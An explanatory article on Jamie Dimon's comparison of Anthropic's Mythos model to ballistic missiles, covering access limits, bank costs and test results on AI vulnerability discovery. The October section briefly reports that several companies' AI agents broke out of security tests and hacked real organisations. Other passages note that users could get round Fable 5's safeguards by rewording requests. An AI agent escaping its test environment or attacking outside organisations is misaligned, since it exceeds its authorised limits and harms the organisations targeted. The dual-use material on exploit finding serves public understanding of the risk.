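# Jamie Dimon's comparison of Anthropic's Mythos to ballistic missiles

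## What Dimon said about Mythos in July 2026

On Wednesday 15 July 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the American bank JPMorgan Chase, compared Anthropic's AI model Mythos to a ballistic missile. He was defending the US government's limits on who may use Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic had released the model to a small group of organisations in April. Dimon was speaking at the Pennsylvania Defense and Innovation Summit, a two-day meeting that Senator Dave McCormick hosted at the US Army War College in Carlisle.

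FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’* has the fullest version of Dimon's remarks. He called the risks "a real issue" and said the government was limiting the model's release not to keep it from small banks but to be certain, "when we roll out this stuff", that it was "being controlled", because "you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos basically". EconDash's *Jamie Dimon says broad access to Mythos would be like giving 'ballistic missiles to individuals'*, a copy of Business Insider's story, adds that Dimon thought the government had been "on top of" the issue "at this point". Reuters' *JPMorgan CEO Dimon says Anthropic’s Mythos AI risks are a ‘real issue’* (2026) includes the missile line but omits "basically", a word that suggests Dimon meant the comparison loosely.

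Only FStech reports Dimon's point about small banks, and it paraphrases him, so his exact words are unknown. It is also unknown whether McCormick had asked about small banks. The point addresses an obvious suspicion that the limits favoured large American banks, since JPMorgan had Mythos and many other banks did not. That same week Harriet Rees, chief information officer at the British bank Starling, told Reuters that the main UK banks with access were regional operations of US lenders.

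The limits had also changed by the time Dimon defended them. In June the government had ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its top models, but it had since lifted that order. According to Quartz, Anthropic and federal authorities were still discussing which other organisations could have access to Mythos.

Dimon has led JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, for twenty years. The bank has used Mythos since April to test its defences. A month after the bank got Mythos, Dimon said hundreds of employees were working full time to strengthen its systems.

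### The session in Carlisle

Accounts differ on which day Dimon spoke and who was with him. Reuters, in a report filed on 15 July, gives the day as Wednesday, as does Zhao Ying's *戴蒙警告* ("Dimon warns"), an article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. Business Insider gives Thursday, which cannot be right because the organiser's programme, Senator Dave McCormick's *Run of Show* (2026), schedules the summit from Tuesday 14 July to 17:00 on Wednesday 15 July.

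Accounts differ on who appeared with Dimon. FStech puts him on an "Investing in America" panel with President Trump, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Mike Gallagher, who heads the defence business of the software company Palantir. The programme lists "Investing in America" as a half-hour conversation between Dimon and McCormick at 13:00, and Business Insider describes the same pairing under the same title. Gallagher moderated a panel on AI and national security at 11:40, and Trump's slot was at 14:30. Business Insider names Trump, Hegseth and Gallagher together, but as prominent people at the summit. FStech may have mistaken that list for the panel's line-up, which would explain why it names exactly those three, but this is a guess.

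Dimon shared a stage with Trump that afternoon. Trump closed the summit with a roundtable, according to City & State Pennsylvania's *$10B in investments, the evolving nature of war* (2026). Salena Zito's Washington Examiner article, *Reigniting the American dream* (2026), places Dimon there with Trump, McCormick, Hegseth and the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll. Zito quotes Dimon on shipyard jobs, welders' pay and the "arsenal of democracy", but not on Mythos. The official index entry for the session, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks at the Pennsylvania Defense and Innovation Summit in Carlisle, Pennsylvania* (2026), gives Trump's start time as 3:33 p.m., about an hour behind schedule. It lists Dimon but not Gallagher, and its subjects include artificial intelligence but not Mythos or Anthropic.

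So Dimon almost certainly made the missile remark in the earlier conversation with McCormick. He could have repeated it in passing at the roundtable, since an index can omit brief remarks, but there is no account of him doing so.

The exact wording is slightly less certain. Video of Trump's roundtable is public on PBS (2026), with an Associated Press report, but no recording or transcript of the Dimon–McCormick conversation appears to be public. The quotation therefore relies on journalists' reports, which differ by at most one word but may not all be independent. Quartz, for example, credits the words to Bloomberg. Nobody has published the surrounding exchange, including whatever McCormick said to bring the subject up.

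### Mythos and software flaws

Mythos is Anthropic's most capable line of Claude models, which are large language models trained on large amounts of text and computer code. Besides answering questions, it can read a program, run it, try unusual inputs and write further programs to test what it finds. In April Anthropic kept the first version from the general public because, according to EconDash, the company thought it was too good at finding serious flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that Mythos had found almost 300 such flaws in the web browser Firefox, where an earlier model had found roughly 20, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 followed in June, along with Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic opened to the public with safeguards (training, filters and account checks meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests). Dimon spoke only of "Mythos",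 but in July the current version was Mythos 5.

The flaws in question are vulnerabilities, which let someone make software do things its owner does not allow. Many bugs, such as a misaligned button, are not vulnerabilities. An exploit is a working program or method that uses a vulnerability, and writing one can take far more skill than noticing the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists (the maker has had zero days to work on one). A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it.

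Suppose a company sells a program for storing documents, and several hundred law firms run it on their own machines. Every document has a number. When a client asks for document 1041, the program checks that the client has logged in, but not that the document belongs to that client. The missing check is the vulnerability. A client changes 1041 to 1042 in the browser's address bar and sees a stranger's divorce papers.

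At that point somebody has found a flaw but done little harm with it. The exploit is a script of perhaps ten lines that requests every document number from 1 to 100,000 and saves whatever comes back. It will work at any firm where the person running it can get a login, because all the firms use the same program. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the program's maker doesn't know about it. Once someone tells the maker, its programmers add a line that checks whether the person requesting a document owns it, and they release the corrected version as a patch. Installing the patch closes the hole, but a firm that waits a month may be worse off than before, since an attacker can now compare the old and new versions and work out the flaw from the line that changed.

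Real vulnerabilities are often much harder to find than this one, and the worst let an outsider run their own commands on someone else's machine. But the order of events is the same, and attackers and defenders both start by searching for the flaw. A model that reads the document program and notices the missing check is useful both to the company that wrote the program and to a blackmailer. People in the field call such technology dual-use. This dual use explains both why banks wanted Mythos and why Dimon could call it a missile.

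### The argument behind the comparison

Dimon described a policy and followed it with a "because", which makes the remark an argument, if a very compressed one. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Mythos gives its user the power to do great damage.
2. A broad release would put that power in the hands of individuals.
3. Power of this kind is something that only states should hold.
4. Access to Mythos can be controlled.

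The conclusion is that someone should control access before any broad release.

Dimon came close to stating two parts of this: that a roll-out would arm individuals, and that control should come with it. He conveyed the great damage through the image of the missile. The other two premises are reconstructions. Dimon did not say in Carlisle that only states should have such power, and he did not argue that control is possible. But without something like the first premise, it is unclear what would be wrong with individuals having the model, and without the second, recommending control would have little point.

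The word "individuals" has caused some confusion. When Dimon spoke, only a limited group of organisations had Mythos 5, and the public could not sign up for it. He was warning about what a broad release would do. Quartz and Zhao both read him this way, and the full sentence supports them, since "when we roll out this stuff" refers to a future event. Without that clause, "you're giving" sounds like a complaint about something already happening. TechRadar's *'You're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos'* omits the clause in its headline, and The News International's *‘A real issue’* (2026) omits it in its subheading.

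It is hard to say how many readers this misled, but those two were not typical. Byoviral's *Dimon Warns of Broad Mythos Access, Calling It a Real Issue* (2026) collects ten headlines from the days around the speech, eight of them about Mythos. Four of the eight refer to "broad" access, and most of the other four refer to "access" or "risks" being a "real issue". None gives the missile line on its own.

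But individuals already had something close to Mythos. Anthropic had restored public access to Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 1 July, two weeks before the summit. If Fable 5 was safe for the public to use, the danger Dimon saw must lie in what its safeguards hold back. But the government had concluded in June that users could get round the safeguards, and if they can, part of the broad release he was warning about had arguably begun. Dimon did not distinguish between releasing Mythos 5 as the approved organisations have it and releasing the same abilities behind filters. The premise about individuals is much more plainly true of the first.

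Dimon offered no figures in Carlisle for the size of the damage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in early April that he had received a briefing on Mythos before its release. By the summer he had publicly described the technology as "a weapon that could be used to attack", in *Jamie Dimon talks Trump, AI and America’s future on The Axios Show* (2026), and the danger as "very high risk", in American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. In October he said that AI had raised cyber risk ten-fold, according to The News International's *Jamie Dimon warns Anthropic Mythos sent AI cyber risk up ‘10-fold’* (2026). These judgements carry some weight because his bank works with the model, but they are not measurements. The premise needs evidence about the whole path from a flaw to a working exploit to actual harm, and about uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than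 with the tools they would otherwise have. If only experts could use Mythos to attack, and they already had roughly equivalent tools, the comparison would not be justified.

Missiles were a familiar subject in that setting. The Associated Press noted that the war in Iran had run down American stocks of missiles and interceptors, and Trump used the roundtable to announce contracts for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. Dimon presumably chose the comparison because, for an audience of generals and arms manufacturers, a ballistic missile is the standard example of something that governments own and private people do not.

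Taken strictly, though, the idea that only states should hold such power would rule out JPMorgan's own use of Mythos, which had been going on for three months. Dimon also gave an assurance that the government did not mean to keep small banks out, which suggests he was not asking for a state monopoly. His remarks fit better with a weaker premise, that nobody should hold this power without first satisfying some authority that they will use it responsibly. This is closer to how governments treat explosives or dangerous pathogens than to how they treat ballistic missiles. The weaker premise is easier to accept, but it doesn't settle who does the vetting or by what test, which is what most of the practical disagreement over Mythos is about.

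Dimon's word "controlled" can also be read in two ways. Reuters took him to mean that access to advanced AI capabilities must be controlled, while Business Insider took him to mean that the model itself must be controllable once it is released. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access, controls access through a list of approved organisations. The safeguards on Fable 5 control what the model will do for the people who have it. Either kind of control can fail without the other. A rival could make the approved list useless by releasing an equally capable model to everyone, and users could learn to word their requests to get past the filters.

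Whichever he meant, Dimon was not calling for a ban. He said "when we roll out", and an official who fully agreed with him could still open Mythos to the public the following year if the controls were ready.

The four premises also don't quite establish the conclusion, even if all of them are true, because they leave out the harm that restricting access can do. A small bank loses nothing by being denied a ballistic missile, but without Mythos its programmers must keep looking for the bank's vulnerabilities with weaker tools, while larger competitors and perhaps some attackers use stronger ones. FStech paraphrases Dimon as replying that the limits are not meant to shut out small banks. That may well be true, but a small bank without Mythos is just as exposed if its exclusion was unintended.

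## Dimon's other statements and JPMorgan's interest

Dimon had been talking about Mythos for more than three months when he compared it to ballistic missiles, and he has talked about it several times since. He thought from the start that AI made cyberattacks worse, and he described this effect in stronger terms as his bank used the model. His attitude to the companies that make such models seems to have changed more. In May he praised Anthropic, and in November he reportedly likened AI companies to arsonists. JPMorgan has interests on several sides of the question because it uses Mythos, buys a lot of other AI and is a target for hackers.

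### April and May

Dimon first commented before Anthropic had released the model. In the interview Axios published in early April, he said that AI, and especially AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), make cyber risk "far worse". Axios listed cyber among ten unranked risks from the conversation, along with China, private credit and "rogue AI". Dimon had already been briefed on Mythos, but Axios does not quote him on the model.

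The briefing slightly weakens a point Dimon made later. In May he noted that his annual letter to shareholders had called cybersecurity JPMorgan's biggest risk for years. American Banker dates that letter to two weeks before Mythos came out, but Axios expected it in the week of the release, a week after its interview. If Axios was right, the letter appeared after the briefing and isn't evidence that Dimon saw the danger coming without Anthropic's help. He may well have seen it anyway, since banks have worried about hackers for decades.

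A week after the release, on JPMorgan's earnings call of 14 April, Dimon sounded calmer. Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks* quotes him at length. He said the bank was testing Mythos and that the model "does create additional vulnerabilities", but that JPMorgan was "very well protected" even though AI had "made it worse". Ground News' *Jamie Dimon says Anthropic's Mythos reveals 'a lot more vulnerabilities' for cyberattacks* records that CNBC's headline used the phrase "a lot more vulnerabilities". American Banker later described Dimon as playing down the risk on the same call.

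Both readings are fair, because Dimon was reassuring about his own bank but uneasy about everything connected to it. He told the analysts that banks were "rather well protected" but that the things they rely on might not be. Observer's *Wall Street CEOs’ First Reactions to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that he named exchanges as one of those "other layers of risks". He was also speaking on an earnings call, where a chief executive has strong reason to sound calm because shareholders are listening.

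Two weeks later, at an investment conference in Oslo on 28 April, an interviewer asked Dimon for his top concerns and he immediately answered "Cyber". Pringle (2026), in *For years, the risk Jamie Dimon was most concerned about was geopolitics*, treats this as a change, because Dimon had for years named geopolitics as the greatest risk to the world economy. This doesn't contradict his letter, which was about the greatest risk to JPMorgan. He had long ranked cyber risk first for the bank, and now he seems to rank it first for everyone. He still named global political tensions as the most dramatic danger in the longer term.

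On 5 May, Dimon appeared beside Dario Amodei at an event Anthropic hosted in New York. The moderator, Andrew Ross Sorkin, asked whether the "freakout" over AI-enabled attacks was warranted. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* that neither man said yes or no. Dimon called the danger "very high risk". According to Banking Dive, he also called it "a temporary thing" and thought JPMorgan could probably deal with the flaws in its own applications in "a year or so".

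Speaking on the same stage as Dimon, Amodei said that other AI companies were about three months behind Anthropic and Chinese models six to twelve months behind, and that defenders had roughly that long to fix what Mythos had found. By Dimon's estimate, JPMorgan, the country's largest bank, would finish its repairs at about the time the slowest of those competitors caught up, and well after the fastest did. Dimon also said that companies used to have a week or two to install a patch and that they now had "like minutes". He wanted the big banks to work together on patching the open-source software they share.

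Dimon's remarks at the event are the main evidence that he approved of how Anthropic had handled Mythos, but two outlets interpreted his key sentence differently. American Banker reported him as saying that the company did the right thing by "giving people a chance to study it". Banking Dive interpreted the same words as a call for Amodei to release more detail, which required adding several words in square brackets. American Banker's version is more natural because Anthropic had already begun a staged release of the kind Dimon described, and he was a guest at the company's own event. In both versions, he favoured letting defenders examine the model before everyone else got it.

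In May, though, Dimon was endorsing a company's voluntary decision. His only reported request to government that day was to stop "overburdening" banks that had eight regulators asking the same questions. By the time he spoke in Carlisle in July, the government was deciding who could have Mythos, and he defended that too. This was a shift, but his view of the model need not have changed, because both times he supported the arrangement then keeping Mythos out of general circulation.

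### August to November

On 5 August, Dimon gave CNBC an interview in Los Angeles, mostly about housing, interest rates and the Olympics. Reuters had reported that morning that he was personally asking other chief executives to join the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group through which companies in different industries prepare for attacks on the systems they all depend on. *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) attributes the news to two people familiar with the matter. Dimon confirmed it on air, but credited Tom Fanning, a former chief executive of the utility Southern Company, with setting up the group "a long time ago" and called himself "a support cast member" (CNBC, 2026).

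He gave "Mythos and risk to physical assets" as the reason for strengthening the group. In April he had talked about exchanges, but now he was talking about telephone networks, power and water, any of which could stop a bank from working if it failed. The members were to exchange information on patching, share what worked, rehearse their response to an attack and deal with the government together. Dimon said the aim was to help all banks and not only the big ones, which echoes his July remarks about small banks. But advice on patching is much less than access to the model, and he did not say that the Alliance would provide that access.

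In the same interview, Dimon said he was "really not that worried" about the cost of AI. He said that some models cost a hundredth of what others do and that JPMorgan would send easy work to the cheaper ones. Jeremy Barnum, the bank's finance chief, had called its spending on AI usage trivial for the first half of the year but forecast a "meaningful acceleration" in the second.

Dimon said in a Bloomberg television interview in October that cyber risk had risen ten-fold. It is unclear what the figure measures. The News International links it to the risks facing JPMorgan, while Sky News Arabia's *نموذج "مايثوس" من أنثروبيك ضاعف مخاطر الأمن السيبراني 10 مرات* (2026) applies it to the whole world. The figure is best read as meaning that the risk has risen a great deal.

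The interview came during a loud argument about whether AI threatened humanity, after several companies' agents broke out of security tests and hacked real organisations. Dimon stayed out of the argument, saying, "I'm not going to get hysterical over, 'Is it existential or not?'" He added that the bank was "rolling up our sleeves" to fix the problem, almost the same phrase he had used about the Alliance in August. A week after the interview, PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reported that JPMorgan would not let outside AI agents move money or pay bills from customers' accounts. The rule protects customers and also keeps other companies' software from coming between them and the bank.

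Dimon's harshest remark is the least well documented. On 6 December the Financial Times reported that he had compared using the most advanced AI models for cyber defence to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". He had said it at an event in November, soon after a major outage in JPMorgan's consumer business. *Jamie Dimon Says It's Like "Buying A Fire Extinguisher From The Arsonists"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) says the newspaper's sources were "people familiar with the matter". *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* ("Arsonists come selling fire extinguishers! Banks rage at AI giants") (Dong Jing, 2026), the fullest account of the report in another outlet, describes the sources the same way and puts the outage only days before the event. Neither article names the event or blames the outage on AI.

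The quotation is secondhand, no witness is named, and the sentences around it are unknown. Dimon may have been joking. But the image is typical of his style, and executives at two other large banks told the Financial Times that they shared the resentment.

If Dimon did make the arsonist comparison, his view of the AI companies had soured since the spring. The settings explain part of the contrast, since guests rarely insult their hosts on stage and people speak more freely when they don't expect to be quoted. But the blame also shifted from the people who might get hold of the model, the subject of the missile comparison, to its manufacturer. Between the two remarks, Dimon told CNBC that the new models are "so good and so powerful" that they also create the risk, which combined some of his admiration in May with some of his complaint in November.

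Dimon's view of the danger itself changed less. In April, August and October he said that AI had made an old problem worse, and each time he treated it as work to be done. But he stopped saying that the problem would be temporary, at least in the interviews that reporters covered.

### JPMorgan's position

Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in April that JPMorgan was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. The bank tests its own systems and coordinates with suppliers and other banks on what it finds. Quartz (2026) dates Dimon's statement about hundreds of employees to May. American Banker, Banking Dive and Lichtenberg do not mention it in their accounts of the Anthropic event, so he may have said it elsewhere that month.

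JPMorgan has a few other documented ties with Anthropic. Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing's members, so some of their early work with Mythos was free, though JPMorgan's share is not public. Lichtenberg calls Dimon "a freshly-minted Anthropic partner" and says the May event ended several days of announcements aimed at Wall Street. Fortune (2026) described the announcements as perhaps the most aggressive attempt yet by an AI company to win the financial industry's business. Because Dimon heads the largest American bank, his appearance had some value to that campaign regardless of what he said.

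JPMorgan earns fees from large share sales, so Dimon also has a reason not to offend Anthropic, which may be planning one. When CNBC's interviewer mentioned that people expected Anthropic to go public, Dimon said he couldn't talk about specific companies, and added that JPMorgan talks to many that want to go public. Bankers usually answer that way whether or not they have been hired, so his reply doesn't show whether Anthropic has hired JPMorgan.

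A skeptic of the July warning could reasonably point to this and to the advantage that the limits gave JPMorgan over banks without the model. Dimon was defending those limits in front of an administration whose goodwill matters to a bank that has promised to direct $1.5 trillion over ten years towards national security and economic resilience. Making Mythos sound more frightening also makes it easier to justify a short list of approved users that includes JPMorgan.

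The part of this case about rivals is weaker than it looks. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and BNY were all testing Mythos by mid-April, so JPMorgan had an advantage over smaller and foreign banks but not over its closest competitors. Even if JPMorgan patches every program it owns, it can still lose a day's business when an exchange, a supplier or a power company goes down. Dimon had been making that point since April, and it gives the bank a selfish reason to want more defenders equipped, including some of its competitors.

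The other banks also provide a rough test of whether early access makes an executive sound alarmed. Ted Pick, head of Morgan Stanley, which also had Mythos, said on his earnings call, "AI is our friend, OK?" David Solomon of Goldman Sachs said there was "nothing new" in his bank's attention to cyber risk. Robin Vince of BNY came closest to Dimon, calling AI a "superpower" that people can use for good or evil. The test is rough because all these comments date from April, when Dimon too was telling investors that his bank was well protected. Still, the comments suggest that the missile comparison was Dimon's own idea and not the standard line of banks with access.

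Bank supervisors also issued warnings. FStech's *JPMorgan chief ‘scouting CEOs for cross-sector AI group’* reports that in June Sam Woods, then Britain's chief banking supervisor, said UK banks remained worryingly exposed to attacks by advanced AI models, and the European Central Bank ordered euro-zone banks to prepare defence plans. Supervisors have their own reasons to be cautious, since people blame them when banks fail, but they don't gain when JPMorgan gets a model before its rivals do.

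Dimon's experience and incentives are reasons to trust him. His bank has run the model on real systems since April and would bear much of the loss if criminals broke into them, so it should want an accurate estimate of the risk. His language also grew stronger after the testing began, from "very well protected" in mid-April to "very high risk" three weeks later, which suggests that the testing may have increased his concern. His change of audience, from shareholders to an AI company's guests, and other news about the model may also explain some of the change.

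But JPMorgan's experience is relevant to only part of what he said in July. The bank knows what Mythos can find when a large organisation uses it on its own software, with access to the source code and hundreds of specialists to check the results. The missile remark was about individuals, who would have none of this. Nothing in Dimon's public statements suggests that the bank has tested how far a lone attacker would get with the model, and he has not given even a rough count of the flaws it found at JPMorgan. There is a good reason to keep quiet about flaws that nobody has fixed yet, but it means outsiders have to take his word for how serious they are.

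### Who pays for the repairs

The complaint behind the arsonist remark is about money. A veteran adviser to large American banks told the Financial Times that AI creates a problem and the technology companies then offer to fix it "at a price", and that "annoyed would be a mild term" for how executives feel. One bank's chief executive said it had moved nearly all its work to cheaper models and used the expensive ones only for the weaknesses that the leading AI companies had exposed. Dimon had predicted the move to cheaper models in August, but he hadn't mentioned an exception for security work, where the bank felt it had to buy the best.

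Some of the executives expect the cost to cancel out their promised savings from AI. According to Dong, a senior figure at a large American bank said that updating its systems would cost more than the productivity gains the bank had promised. HSBC's chief information officer, Stuart Riley, told staff that the bank was redirecting its technology teams towards protection from cyberattack. Evident Insights' *Much ado about Mythos* (2026) had already warned in the spring that spending on patching would cut the budget for AI tools that earn revenue.

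The largest figure in the dispute concerns encryption, which is a separate problem from the flaws that made Mythos famous. A patch can fix a flaw in one program, but nearly all programs rely on encryption, the mathematics that keeps payments and passwords secret. If it weakens, banks must replace it everywhere. Regulators had already asked banks to move their most important systems by 2031, and the rest by 2035, to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Shortly before the Financial Times story, the US National Security Agency said that technology companies had announced discoveries posing a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Katharine Braddick, who now runs the Bank of England's supervisory arm, told lawmakers that a danger expected from quantum computing might come from frontier AI.

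Boston Consulting Group estimates that a rushed replacement would cost the banking industry $25 billion, against about $12 billion for an orderly one. Headlines use the first number, but quantum computers would have forced banks to spend the $12 billion anyway. AI accounts for the other $13 billion or so, which is the cost of rushing. JPMorgan alone spent $27.3 billion running its business in one recent quarter, according to Tiarsmith. Spread over many banks and several years, the extra cost is unpleasant but hardly crippling, although it excludes what banks spend finding and patching ordinary flaws.

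The banks also share some responsibility for the hurry, since they would have less left to do if they had started earlier. Dong cites an early assessment in which a Hong Kong regulator scored banks there 2.3 out of 10 for their readiness to change encryption, and a European finding that only 8% of EU banks had a plan for doing it.

Calling the AI companies arsonists has a similar problem. An arsonist starts the fire, but Mythos finds flaws that programmers at the banks and their suppliers had already put in the software. Dimon has blurred this distinction more than once, saying in April that the model "does create" vulnerabilities and in October that AI "created" them. A closer comparison would be a locksmith who builds a tool that opens half the doors in town, lends it to a few householders so they can check their own, and then charges for further use. The doors were never secure, but they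 were much safer while nobody had the tool, and the householders are entitled to resent the bill.

Amodei has defended Anthropic by pointing to steps it took that were "pro-safety and commercially costly". According to Wisevoter's *JPMorgan's Dimon Likens AI Protection to Arsonist's Extinguisher* (2026), his example was postponing the launch of the company's latest model to allow for greater security. Dong identifies the model as Mythos and says the delay allowed more work on cyber defence. The claim that this was commercially costly is believable, because during the delay Anthropic could not sell Mythos to the general public and was giving approved organisations credits to use it.

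This doesn't quite answer the banks' complaint about having to pay for the repairs. A company can lose money by waiting and still profit later from customers who are afraid to go without its product. The staged release may even have helped Anthropic do so, since it got the biggest banks using Mythos in the same weeks that Anthropic was courting their industry. Offering to keep defensive use free or cheap, as the credits did for a time, would have answered the banks more directly.

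Besides money, competition is a source of friction. In early December PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reported that banks feared sharing proprietary knowledge with AI developers because it might help train future competitors. A bank that uses Mythos to repair its systems may therefore be relying on a future competitor.

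## What Mythos can do with software flaws

The first premise of Dimon's argument is that Mythos gives its user the power to do great damage. He gave no figures for the damage, but Anthropic, its partners and the British government have published many relevant test results. The tests separately measure four abilities that news reports tend to treat as one, and Mythos is much better at some of them than at others.

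In the law firms' document program, someone finds the flaw by noticing the missing check and proves it is real by fetching one stranger's file. The exploit is the script that collects every file. Carrying an attack through means moving from there into the firm's email, payroll and backups while its security staff try to shut the intruder out.

Most of the evidence from real software concerns Mythos Preview, the first version, which Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April 2026. Dimon's July remark was about Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 followed in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 puts Mythos 5 only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on tests of hacking skill, so the older results are a fair guide to the model he meant.

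### Why Anthropic held back the April version

Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such skills to spread before long to people who would not use them safely, which could severely harm economies, public safety and national security. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quotes Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, as calling the model "extremely autonomous".

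In Anthropic's fuller technical report of the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expected strong models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because developers can use them to fix bugs before releasing new code. But they thought attackers might gain more in the short run if companies released such models carelessly. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities the team had found were still unpatched, and a limited release would give defenders time to work on them. The model's hacking skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking, which is a reason to expect it in other companies' models too.

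Six weeks later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they had worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits, and to combine those into complete attacks, than about its skill at finding flaws. Anthropic said the same day, in a progress update titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that nobody, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later, with safeguards that pass hacking requests to an older, weaker model.

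Such reasons also make good advertising. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) and complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. Tests that outsiders designed, ran or checked therefore deserve extra weight, though there are fewer of them.

### How the model searches a program

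Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and told Mythos Preview, in a short paragraph, to look for a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. It then dropped or refined the guess and tried again. It finished by either reporting that it had found nothing or writing a bug report with a demonstration that others could repeat.

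Many copies of Mythos work at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model ranked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy reads the reports and throws out trivial ones. Human specialists check the most serious findings before Anthropic sends them to the people who maintain the software.

Anthropic calls a discovery autonomous when nobody helped during the search. People still chose the program, supplied the code, paid for hundreds of runs and checked the results. That is a lot of human help, as sceptics say, but it doesn't explain why Mythos Preview did better than earlier models, because Carlini and colleagues had used the same simple set-up with those.

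Attackers often lack a program's source code. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can reconstruct a plausible version of it from the compiled program and then search that version for flaws. They used this method to find flaws in commercial browsers and operating systems, but gave no details that outsiders could check because none of the flaws had a patch yet.

### Finding flaws

Two flaws became the standard examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines remotely. Automated tools had missed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, despite running the faulty line of code five million times.

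Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000, which turned up the old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

Anthropic chose these examples, as sceptics point out, but it had few to choose from, because it would describe in detail only flaws that somebody had already patched. Both flaws are notable more for their age than for the danger they pose. The OpenBSD flaw can crash a machine but doesn't give an attacker control of it, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit.

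According to the progress update, Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read) by 22 May and identified 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

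Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. This is presumably the source of Amodei's comparison with an earlier model. That model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026). Fourteen were of high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. So the older model was already very good at finding flaws, and the two searches may have differed in length and budget.

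It is hard to judge how much better Mythos is at finding flaws, mainly because the results also depend on how much is spent running it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing's members had just received free usage credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

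AISLE, a security start-up, showed that even small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased when given short passages of code. That is much easier than finding the flaws among thousands of files. But somebody could feed a cheap model every passage in turn, and the usefulness of doing so would depend mainly on how many false alarms the model raised.

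The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, which makes it a hard test and unlike the average bank's software.

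Schneier wrote that the claim that Mythos was superior at finding vulnerabilities was "just not true". Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but found it unclear how much it outperformed earlier models on an equal budget.

Anthropic's later results support the sceptics on this point. In one of its in-house tests, a model is given a starting point in an open-source program, with no hint about what is wrong, and must make the program crash through a memory error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, a model on general sale, did this about 79% of the time. Anthropic also lets ordinary users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which suggests that it does not think finding them is the dangerous part.

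The newest version of Mythos may have reopened a gap over Opus. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.6% on a test called CVE Rediscovery, whose name suggests finding already catalogued flaws again. Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, beating Mythos 5.1's 78.3%.

### Proving that the flaws are real

Maintainers of open-source software have received large numbers of worthless bug reports written by AI, so the share that describe real flaws matters as much as the total. Some kinds of flaw can be checked automatically. Most of the April examples were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for its data. A standard tool detects these errors as they happen, so it won't confirm one that doesn't exist.

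The missing check in the document program is a logic error. The program runs exactly as written, and only someone who knows what it should do can see the problem. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview was good at spotting these errors too, but said they could not confirm them with nearly the same certainty.

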